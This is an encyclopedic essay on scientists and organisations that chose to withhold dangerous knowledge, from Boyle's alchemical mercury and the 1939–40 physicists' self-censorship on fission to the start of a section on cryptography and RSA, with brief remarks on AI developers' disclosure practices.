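# Private groups that withheld dangerous knowledge, from nuclear fission to AI models

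## What it means for a private group to hold dangerous knowledge

Scientists, companies, journals and professional bodies sometimes learn things that could help someone do serious harm. Some have decided for themselves not to share what they knew, usually without any law requiring it. Their decisions affect people who had no part in them. The practice is open to doubt because others can often find the same thing themselves, and because it is seldom obvious why outsiders should accept the group's judgement.

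An early example is a paper that the chemist Robert Boyle published as B. R. in 1676. *Of the Incalescence of Quicksilver with Gold, Generously Imparted by B. R.* reported a kind of mercury that, unlike ordinary mercury, grew hot when he mixed it with powdered gold. The historian Hunter explains in *Alchemy in the Transactions* (2015) that this effect suggested Boyle had found the "philosophical mercury" with which alchemists hoped to turn base metals into gold. Boyle told readers how to test their own mercury for the effect, but he withheld the method of preparation. He wrote that he would stay silent until the "wise and skilful" had told him whether the mercury's good in medicine would exceed the "political inconveniences" if it fell "into ill hands".

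Isaac Newton read the paper and wrote on 26 April 1676 to Henry Oldenburg, who edited the journal that had printed it. In the letter, which the Newton Project has transcribed, Newton approved of Boyle's reserve. He doubted that this particular mercury was much use, but thought it might lead to something that nobody could communicate "without immense dammage to the world" if the alchemical writers were right. He trusted Boyle to keep "high silence" until someone competent had determined how significant it was, and he asked Oldenburg to keep the letter private. Hunter writes that Oldenburg took the hint and that the journal never printed another article like it.

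The fear was groundless, because no preparation of mercury makes gold. Newton himself still wanted the knowledge, and after Boyle's death he searched for Boyle's alchemical processes with help from the philosopher John Locke. The Science History Institute's *Roth Mallor's Work*, a manuscript in Newton's hand, contains part of a transmutation process from a tract that Boyle had received. According to *Newton and alchemy* (2010), the three men traded alchemical secrets and pledged each other to silence.

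### Custody, trade secrets, classification and priority

Dangerous knowledge is true information, or a working tool that embodies it, that could help someone do serious harm. Custody is a group's practice of holding such knowledge and deciding who else may have it, and the custodian is the person, company, journal or association that does this. Boyle's mercury was not dangerous knowledge, because the danger was imaginary, but outsiders without the recipe had little way of knowing that.

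Custody requires a decision to withhold, so a laboratory that never gets round to writing up a result holds it without being its custodian. A custodian may still share a good deal. Boyle let Oldenburg, and later Viscount Brouncker, the president of the Royal Society, mix the mercury and gold in their own hands, so both could vouch for the heat without knowing how to make the mercury.

From the outside, a trade secret looks similar to dangerous knowledge that a group withholds. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) for trade-secret law sets two main conditions. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it. Neither condition concerns danger, and the owner may license the secret to anyone who pays. A rival who works it out independently, or who takes the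 product apart to see how it functions, has done nothing improper under the statute. A company loses an advantage to such a rival, but for a custodian who feared the harm, independent rediscovery (someone outside the group finding the same thing without a leak) may defeat the whole purpose of secrecy, even when it is lawful.

Unlike a private group, a state can impose secrecy on people who never agreed to it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites two American statutes: the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which authorises the government to prohibit publication of patent applications with national security implications. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues, in a discussion of AI, that a classification scheme can extend to research done outside government, and anyone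 who published that research would face the same consequences as for publishing other classified material. A private custodian can reject a manuscript, dismiss an employee or hold a customer to a contract, but it has no comparable power over a stranger who makes the same discovery, so it depends far more on voluntary cooperation.

Scientists also delay publication so that they can finish the work before a rival hears of it and takes the credit. They still intend to publish, because they get no credit for a result that nobody sees, whereas a custodian who fears harm may not want to publish at all.

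Most custodians have several of these motives at once. Boyle worried about ill hands, but one of the chief reasons he gave for withholding was the letters he would get from curious readers. A weakness in his hand kept him from writing his own replies, and he thought the subject unfit for a secretary. Motives also mix because the group able to withhold something is usually the one that discovered or built it and stands to gain money or credit from it, so the same secrecy protects both the public and the group's business.

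It is hard to tell from outside why an AI company withholds information. Developers can see their training data, in-house test results and any safety problems that arose while building a model, but outsiders mostly cannot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies leave much of this information undisclosed and that some of it is proprietary. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, accepts both safety and commercial confidentiality as grounds for restricting what researchers release, but warns that an exception for hazardous information can become a "cover for selective opacity" if nobody has specified who decides and by what criteria.

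A group's conduct is better evidence of its motive for withholding knowledge than its stated reasons are. A group that fears harm should be willing to give up revenue to keep the restriction, let a critic examine the grounds for it, and release the material once the danger has passed. A company that only wants to protect its lead has no reason to do any of these things. But a group can sincerely hold both motives, and a commercial interest does not prove that the danger isn't real.

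### Information hazards and the thing withheld

The philosopher Bostrom (2011) supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject in *Information Hazards*. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition is broad enough to include film spoilers. Dangerous knowledge is the narrower category of information that someone could use to do serious harm.

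Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of dangerous information. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that a capable person could develop without further help. His example is using a fission reaction to make a bomb. Merely showing that something is possible can prompt others to work on it. An attention hazard arises even when the facts are already public, because pointing to one of them saves an adversary from searching through the rest.

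Attention hazards complicate custody, because an adversary who notices a group hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and invest more in pursuing it. Newton saw this risk in 1676, when he thought Boyle had revealed enough about a preparation that "the fingers of many will itch" to get at it.

How much a group gives away depends on what it withholds. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) ranks what AI researchers can release on an eight-step scale: an idea, a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program in semi-ordinary language), a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. Each step raises the risk of misuse because the recipient needs less skill to reproduce the rest. The order is debatable, since a large trained model costs far more to reproduce than its source code, which the scale ranks as riskier.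 Four broad categories of withheld material are enough to compare cases from different fields.

| What the custodian withholds | What outsiders may still know | What they need in order to get round the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| An idea | Nothing, including that there is anything to look for | The same thought |
| A recipe or method | That the result is possible | Skill and time to find a method that works |
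| A dataset | The result and much of the method | The means to collect or generate the data again |
| A working tool | The idea, and often the method too | Skill, money and equipment to build a copy |

Boyle withheld the recipe for his mercury but volunteered that it could be made in more than one way, with or without antimony, which told other alchemists that the search was worthwhile. Someone who withholds an idea can't say so without revealing part of it, so outsiders usually don't know it is being withheld and can't object. A group that holds a working tool has more options. It can run the tool on its own machines, let selected people use it without giving them a copy, and cut them off if they misuse it.

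What a group withholds also affects whom it keeps out. An expert who knows the method may manage without the tool, but a malicious person with little training may not. Hagendorff describes "deskilling" in machine learning, in which ready-made software and instructions steadily reduce what a user needs to know. Where that happens, the tool becomes the most important thing to withhold, even if the underlying science has been public for years.

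None of this settles whether a custodian should withhold knowledge. Bostrom catalogues the ways information can do harm but does not assess how common or serious the harms are. He notes that the best response is often to do nothing, and that sometimes the remedy is more information, because the danger lies in knowing only part of the truth. He also describes two opposing views. On one view, some future discoveries could be catastrophic in the wrong hands, so society should think harder about which research to encourage, and should include less partial outsiders in the deliberations because scholars tend to favour their own fields. On the other, free inquiry has brought such large benefits, and attempts to curb it are so dangerous, that a firm commitment to openness is the better policy, even though it will sometimes do harm.

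Bostrom gives the second view some strong support, though he does not choose between the two. He writes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he quotes an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to classified information is the chief source of many insiders' power. Bostrom adds that openness may need protection as a habit, because if people excuse convenient exceptions too readily, the norm of truthful reporting may weaken in cases where no danger exists.

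### Two senses of legitimacy

People who dispute whether a custodian is legitimate may be using the word in either of two senses. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish them in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, which discusses bodies such as the World Trade Organization. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right.

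For a custodian, the sociological sense concerns acceptance. Historians can check the record for whether researchers submitted their papers, rivals kept the same silence, and governments left the group alone. The normative sense concerns justification, meaning whether outsiders had good reasons to accept the custodian's decision. A profession may defer to a custodian out of ignorance, or defy one whose warning was sound. Newton would have let the judgement of "a true Hermetic Philosopher" outweigh everyone else's, though he doubted that any such person existed. If Boyle's readers had agreed, the arrangement would have been widely accepted with very little justification.

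Some political theorists resist such a clean split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the purely factual concept to the sociologist Max Weber and contrasts it with David Beetham's view that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people subject to it. Beetham's view is useful here because scientists generally believe in open publication and criticism by peers, so a custodian can fall short of its field's standards even while everyone obeys it.

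Buchanan and Keohane argue that accepting an institution's authority means having reasons to comply that do not depend on approving each of its rulings. This matters for custody because outsiders cannot inspect what a custodian withholds, so they can rarely judge a particular decision on its content. They have to rely on other things, such as the custodian's record, its procedure or the people it consulted. Scholars disagree about which of these gives a custodian a good claim to authority.

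The comparison with the World Trade Organization has limits, because many custodians issue no rules and simply decline to share what they have. The idea of a right to rule fits better when a group asks outsiders to change their conduct, for instance by joining a moratorium (an agreement to pause a kind of research) or by submitting to prepublication review, in which someone checks a paper for dangerous information before it is published.

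### Six questions

Cases of custody differ in what the group withheld and from whom. They also differ in who made the decision, who could check it, how long the restriction lasted, and what ended it.

It matters from whom knowledge is withheld, because very few custodians exclude everybody. Some give vetted users more than the public gets, which is called tiered access. Navaie describes options for AI safety research that range from full publication through redacted versions and controlled access to delayed release. Each excludes a different set of people. A restriction aimed at criminals may mainly affect academic researchers, who need the knowledge as much as insiders do but lack their contacts.

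The person who decides whether to withhold a discovery is often the person who made it, which makes the decision hard to check. *The Law of Stop* (2026), on the legal power to halt AI systems, observes that a model's developer is often the first to know its capabilities and knows them most fully. To judge whether a stop is warranted, someone else needs access to the developer's findings and a real opportunity to test them against contrary evidence. The same is true of a decision to withhold knowledge. A critic who has not seen the material cannot easily show that the danger is exaggerated, and the custodian can refuse any request to see it by citing the danger.

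Navaie proposes a way out of that circle. A committee would review each restriction, and its members would include the lead researcher, at least one independent safety reviewer and one outside expert. They would record who might misuse the material and how, how much harm was plausible, whether a milder measure would be enough, what level of access they had chosen, and when or under what condition they would review the restriction again. They would also sign a public notice that the restriction existed, without revealing the content. Anyone could contest the restriction, and a committee with at least half new members would then decide. The proposal lets a company's internal safety team replace the outside expert where the knowledge is proprietary, which weakens the check in the cases where commercial and safety motives are hardest to separate. Navaie does require a named external reviewer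 for the more serious safety claims.

How long a custodian keeps knowledge secret also depends on whether it sets a date for review. An embargo, which delays publication until an agreed date, lets outsiders hold the custodian to its word when that date arrives. Boyle set no date and planned to stay silent until the wise and skilful had advised him, and he alone would judge who they were. Without a set date, secrecy may still end because of a leak, a rediscovery, a government that takes over the secret, or a change of circumstances that makes the danger small. If a secret lasted ten years because nobody else was looking for it, that is weak evidence that the custodian guarded it well.

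The main cases since the 1930s involve nuclear physicists, cryptographers, molecular biologists, people who find flaws in software, and technology companies, most recently the AI developers of 2026. In each case, people outside government decided to withhold the knowledge or had a large share in that decision. The knowledge ranged from a bare idea to a working tool, and the groups holding it ranged from a few colleagues writing letters to companies with millions of customers.

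## Physicists and nuclear fission, 1934 to 1946

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Nazi Germany for England, began looking for a way to release the energy that physicists knew was in atomic nuclei. He settled on the idea of a chain reaction, and he worried about its use in war years before he knew of any substance that would sustain one.

Neutrons drive such a reaction. They have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. Suppose a neutron strikes a nucleus and sets off a reaction that releases energy and some new neutrons, which then strike other nuclei. Let k be the average number of new neutrons from each reaction that cause another. If k is below 1, the process dies out. If k is exactly 1, it runs at a steady rate, as in a power station. If k is above 1, the number of reactions grows as kⁿ over n generations. With k = 2, the eightieth generation alone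 would split about 1.2 × 10²⁴ nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, eighty generations take about a millionth of a second.

Physicists knew of no suitable reaction until the winter of 1938–39. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin, with Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, who worked out the explanation in exile, then discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus in two. Fission released a great deal of energy, but nobody yet knew whether it also released neutrons, or how many. The number mattered because many neutrons escape from the uranium or hit nuclei that absorb them without splitting. If each fission emits ν neutrons and a fraction p of them cause another fission, then each fission causes k = νp more on average. To keep the reaction going, half the neutrons must cause another fission if ν is 2, but fewer than a third if ν is 3.5. The true figure is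 about 2.5. Anyone deciding whether to spend money on uranium would want to know this number first, and in 1939 Szilard tried to keep it out of print.

### A secret patent and a proposal

Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. He warned officials of a small chance that someone could build "explosive bodies" many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. Weart, who reconstructed the physicists' campaign from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), sees the patent as the only way a scientist then had to restrict the use of his work. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains it differently in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), conducted by the researcher Katja Grace. British law let an inventor assign a weapons patent to the Crown, and security officials and technical experts were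 sure to scrutinize such an application closely. Wellerstein thinks Szilard never imagined that a patent would stop the Germans, but hoped these people would take an interest and fund the research, which the officials did not fund.

Szilard's patent claimed only that if some nuclear process absorbed one neutron and released more than one, a chain reaction would follow. He did not know which process would do this, and the mechanisms he suggested do not work.

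In 1935 Szilard went further and proposed that physicists as a group control the dangerous knowledge. He told one professor that the situation called for something like a conspiracy of the scientists in the field. In a letter to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, he suggested that physicists share results in the dangerous area only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, suspected that he had taken out the patent to make money, and considered secrecy alien to science. They were right that the reactions he had shown them would not work. Szilard had predicted their response, writing that action would look premature to many people until it was too late.

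On 21 December 1938, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. He cancelled the request about a month later, after he heard about fission.

### New York and Paris, January to April 1939

Szilard was by then unemployed and living in New York. He learned of fission from Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, and saw at once that the fragments ought to emit neutrons. The two people most likely to look for them were Frédéric Joliot in Paris and Enrico Fermi, who had just left Fascist Italy for Columbia University. Szilard recalled about two decades later, in *America 1938 through November 1940*, that a fever then kept him in bed for a week or more. Before Szilard recovered, Fermi had talked about chain reactions at a private meeting in Washington.

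Isidor Rabi, a colleague of Fermi's, passed on Szilard's request for secrecy, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. Pressed by Rabi, he put it at ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down something that would probably come to nothing, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

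On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. He said he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. The French team waited some weeks for a cable, heard nothing and assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

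Two pairs of physicists at Columbia University had also found that fission releases neutrons. Szilard had borrowed 2,000 dollars from an inventor friend to rent radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi and Herbert Anderson detected them with a different experiment. Both pairs sent papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia.

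A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met Fermi in Washington and urged him to withhold the results. Fermi held that publication was basic to scientific morality. After a long argument, he said that this was a democracy and that he would accept the wish of the majority, Szilard and Teller. He agreed to have the journal hold the papers. When news of the French publication arrived, Fermi said there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had published the number of neutrons per fission. He also argued that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot would have to agree to withhold his results too, because Columbia could read his results but he could not read Columbia's. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the department.

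While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf sent a telegram on 31 March to Hans Halban, Joliot's collaborator and a friend of Weisskopf's. They proposed that physicists submit papers to journals as usual and that the journals delay printing them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Submission would establish who had discovered what and when, so nobody would lose credit. This was in effect tiered access by country, with an indefinite delay in publication.

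The plan came close to working. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. The Carnegie Institution's group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined. He saw nearly every important American physics paper, so he could put newcomers in touch with the organisers. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that a bomb was feasible and that physicists could keep important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his own institute to wait.

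Joliot refused, for reasons that Weart pieced together from team members' later recollections. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. He and his colleagues could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose both the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought that manuscripts passing between four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. They expected power stations long before bombs, because everyone who imagined a bomb at the time pictured tons of natural uranium. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found the same attitude among nuclear physicists generally. The possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939,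 but physicists thought building one would be a job for the next generation.

A press agency's mistake also hurt the plan. On 24 February Science Service had reported that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, which appear seconds after fission and are too scarce to sustain a chain reaction. On 16 March the agency described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie work. Joliot's team cabled around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", citing the February story. Szilard replied that the Carnegie result was harmless and that the group had since promised to cooperate. Joliot answered that he would publish. The official American history, Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), gives a slightly different cause, a letter in the *Physical Review* that was sent before all the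 Americans had joined the plan. In both accounts, the French thought Americans had already broken the silence they were asking for.

Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too. According to Szilard, Pegram acted on a misunderstanding. Szilard had told Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, about the Columbia results and sworn him to secrecy. Rabi discovered that Goldhaber knew the results and concluded that they were already widely known.

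The second French paper appeared in *Nature* on 22 April and estimated between three and four neutrons per fission. The figure was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to approach their Academy of Sciences. Weart holds that the paper set off the British and German state programmes, and he calls the outcome of Szilard's campaign a disaster. But fission was already public. The National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* counts almost a hundred articles published on it by early October. Columbia's independent measurements also show how soon another laboratory could have supplied the number of neutrons per fission, so a pact to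 withhold it might have gained only some months.

### Self-censorship in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Papers continued to appear in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were both still neutral.

Szilard had meanwhile enlisted Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt, who appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard hoped that the committee would take charge of secrecy. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publication, because they had no reputation to fall back on. The committee did very little. At a meeting in late April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, attending as an observer, suggested that the uranium scientists get together and impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

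In February, Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing his long paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite. By his own account, he and Einstein also used the paper to put pressure on Washington, and Einstein wrote that it would appear in due course if the government took no interest. The threat led to the April meeting, where the committee asked Szilard to hold the paper back. He also persuaded Anderson to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

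That spring Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it to be very low. This made graphite, a form of carbon, a promising material for a reactor. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had decided in favor of publishing a year earlier, this time asked Fermi to keep quiet, and Fermi complied.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a manuscript proposing that uranium-238, the common form of the metal, would turn into a new fissionable element inside a reactor. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not exist. Turner then asked the journal to delay publication.

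The *Physical Review* of 15 June nevertheless carried a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of Turner's process. They were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not connected the work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication. The episode exposed a weakness in leaving the decision to authors, since McMillan and Abelson did not know they had anything to withhold.

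Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was by then setting up a system to catch such papers. He had joined the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, and proposed that it review papers before publication. The council formed a Reference Committee under Luther Eisenhart to cover all fields of military interest, and Breit led its subcommittee on uranium. He wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. Editors who doubted whether a fission paper was safe to print sent Breit a copy. He usually circulated it to the other members and then told the editor their decision. They cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

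Editors and leading physicists agreed, though some were skeptical. Within a year, according to the National Academies, 237 journals were cooperating across every field related to defence. The Smyth Report calls the arrangement "purely voluntary" and very successful in preventing publication. Weart says that physicists ran it without any government participation, but Smyth lists Briggs, a federal official who also chaired the government's uranium committee, as a member of the subcommittee, so the arrangement was not wholly private.

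The war did more than Breit's terms to make his plan succeed where Szilard's had failed. Szilard's telegram of 1939 had also offered to protect priority and let trusted laboratories read the manuscripts, and Tate had known about that plan. But German troops were pursuing the defeated French army as Breit wrote his letters, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told him that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Physicists also had better evidence that the danger was real, and the request now came from a body that American scientists recognised rather than from a refugee without a post. The plan also needed fewer people's consent. In 1939 one laboratory in Paris had been able to wreck the agreement, but now the countries at war had already stopped publishing and American editors could stop most of what was left.

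### Did secrecy about carbon mislead Germany?

Weart argues that the course of the war might conceivably have been different if Fermi and Anderson had published their 1940 measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a light material that slows the fast neutrons from fission without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, a rare form of water that contains the heavier isotope of hydrogen. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they relied on heavy water and never had enough of it.

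In the traditional account, Walther Bothe's mistaken measurement of graphite in Heidelberg in January 1941 left the German programme dependent on Norwegian heavy water, a supply that Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted. *Piles of piles* (2020) repeats this account. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist on the German side, also blamed Bothe, and said that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the experiment.

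Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the wartime reports and reworked the numbers. Bothe measured the diffusion length L, which indicates how far slow neutrons travel through graphite before something absorbs them. From this he calculated the absorption cross section, the effective target area of each atom:

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

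Here N is the number of atoms per unit volume and σₛ is the cross section for scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus. From a length of about 36 centimetres he calculated 9.2 millibarns (a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres). To separate the carbon's contribution from that of its impurities, he burned the graphite, measured 1.7 millibarns for the ash and attributed the other 7.5 to carbon, compared with the 3 that Heisenberg had predicted.

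The Americans and the Germans both used too low a value for σₛ, which inflated all their results by roughly a fifth. Bothe's other problem was boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can ruin graphite for a reactor. Some of the boron escapes as gas when graphite burns, so his ash did not contain all of it. Nobody understood this until the 1950s. Air gaps did not cause his error, because a simulation with even one per cent of air gave a result far from his measurement. Park and colleagues' corrected figures show how much the two countries' materials differed.

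| Material | Impurities, as parts per million of boron | Absorption, millibarns |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| American graphite from purer coke (Speer) | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| The same coke, purified by heat (AGOT) | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 0 | 3.2 |

Bothe was therefore right about the graphite he could get, though wrong about carbon itself. The American advantage came mostly from a very pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Siemens had used imported American coke until the supply ended in January 1940, and later turned to coke made from coal. According to EPJ's summary of the study, Fermi's tests in January 1941 were just as discouraging as Bothe's, and the Americans found the low-boron coke only later that year. If so, the value that Pegram kept out of print in 1940 was a much less complete guide to a working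 reactor than Weart supposed.

Publication could still have helped Bothe, who would have known from an American figure for carbon's neutron absorption that something else in his sample was absorbing neutrons. But Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen detected the boron within months, without American help, although Bothe apparently never heard of the result directly. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, the Germans suspected impurities and worked out how to refine the graphite further, but the Army Ordnance Office, which was paying for the work, ruled out trials because of the cost. A Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues think the manager may have meant graphite purified by heat treatment, which does not remove boron.

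Germany would also have needed a bomb programme to make use of a reactor. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) conclude that it never started one. They put its wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. The historian Mark Walker disagrees with them about how hard the German scientists tried, but agrees that there was no large state programme. Popp and colleagues do think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an aggressive project by about the middle of 1940. This favours Szilard, who was holding back Turner's paper and the carbon value at that time.

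The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report*, which summarises a study Grace did for the institute, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may have made little difference, because Germany was far behind for other reasons. The evidence on graphite supports the second claim more firmly than the first. The physicists still had good reason to be cautious, since by April 1940 they had heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium.

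### What the silence gave away

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flerov searched the foreign journals in a university library for responses to the discovery. He found none, and the best-known American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flerov inferred that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The government approved one later that year. Soviet intelligence had also been receiving reports on the British project, so Flerov's letter was at most one of the causes of the approval.

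This is the attention hazard that Newton had feared from Boyle's paper. The silence was also public. TIME reported during the war that the National Academy and its research council had announced "voluntary censorship" of American scientific journals, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because it had so little new work to print. But Breit's committee was only partly responsible. The Smyth Report says that so many physicists joined war projects that the number of papers sent for review fell almost to nothing. These physicists would have disappeared from the journals even without a censor. German intelligence apparently missed even the enormous workforce at the American bomb plants, so the silence in the journals was a useful clue only to somebody who was looking for it.

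### From a committee to a statute

Wellerstein described to Grace how control passed to the state between 1939 and 1943. Individual physicists first censored themselves, and then the physics journals organised self-censorship for the whole community. Civilian government bodies took over as federal money arrived, and finally the Army, which ran the bomb programme as the Manhattan Project, imposed military secrecy. Wellerstein considers Szilard's campaign for self-censorship more important than the famous letter to Roosevelt, because it led to lasting institutions of secrecy. In *The legacy of nuclear secrecy in the United States* (2019), he writes that physicists themselves began this new era of American science.

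They soon lost control of it. In the spring of 1940, Briggs had wanted to exclude Szilard and Fermi from a meeting about their own research because the matter was secret. They attended only after a presidential adviser objected. When a technical subcommittee that included both men later met, Briggs immediately dissolved it. He feared that Congress would investigate if the government spent heavily on the advice of people who were not long-standing citizens and the research then failed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, once wanted to imprison Szilard as a security risk.

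Most of the people who built the system expected it to be temporary. Even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war, and Smyth hoped in 1945 that the withheld papers would be published so that their authors could get credit. Some were, including Turner's, which the *Physical Review* printed in 1946, nearly six years after he sent it. Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research for Roosevelt, advised President Truman in September 1945 that the country could not maintain full scientific secrecy without changing much of its way of life.

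Congress set up a permanent system with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using it to generate power, except data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided to release. The Act did not distinguish between information from government laboratories and a private citizen's discovery, so an idea in the category was secret from the moment somebody had it, or "born secret", as lawyers call it. Breit's committee, by contrast, had allowed a paper to appear unless reviewers objected, and it had no power over anyone who declined to take part.

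The change soon affected physicists outside the programme. A group at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar and sonar during the war but not on the bomb, held seminars on the physics behind the Smyth Report and turned their notes into a book. One member's child wrote in a letter in the Princeton Alumni Weekly that the group submitted the book in 1946, that security concerns delayed it until 1948, and that the group agreed to drop their discussion of implosion, the method of detonating a plutonium bomb. Other researchers complained that they could not tell what the law allowed them to publish, and asked the Commission for a detailed list of what was not secret.

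No court has settled whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The closest test came in 1979, when the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* over an article about the hydrogen bomb. The author had relied on unclassified sources, and the government dropped the case before a final ruling. Around the same time, National Security Agency officials were considering asking Congress for similar powers over cryptography.

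## Cryptographers and voluntary review of papers, 1975 to the early 1990s

The National Security Agency (NSA) deciphers foreign communications and protects those of the American government. According to *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a set of classified lectures for newcomers to the agency, the NSA had a near-monopoly on cryptography in the United States by the early 1950s and kept it until about 1970. Then businesses began to send payments and personal records between computers, and university researchers took up the subject. The NSA wanted to keep some of their results secret, but it had little legal power over people who had never worked for it, so it eventually asked them to restrain themselves.

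Research on public-key cryptography caused the most alarm. In ordinary cryptography, two people must safely share a secret key before they can exchange encrypted messages. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed giving each person two keys, a public one that anyone can use to encrypt messages to that person and a private one that is needed to decrypt them. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical method, now called RSA. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* explains it step by step. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes the product n together with another number, a. The sender turns the message into a number m and computes c = mᵃ mod n, the remainder when mᵃ is divided by n. The recipient recovers m by computing cˣ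 mod n, where x is a private number such that ax leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). With the primes 3 and 11 and a = 3, n is 33 and x is 7. The message 4 becomes 4³ mod 33 = 31, and 31⁷ mod 33 gives 4 again. An eavesdropper who could factor n could work out x, but nobody then knew a feasible way to factor the product of two fifty-digit primes.

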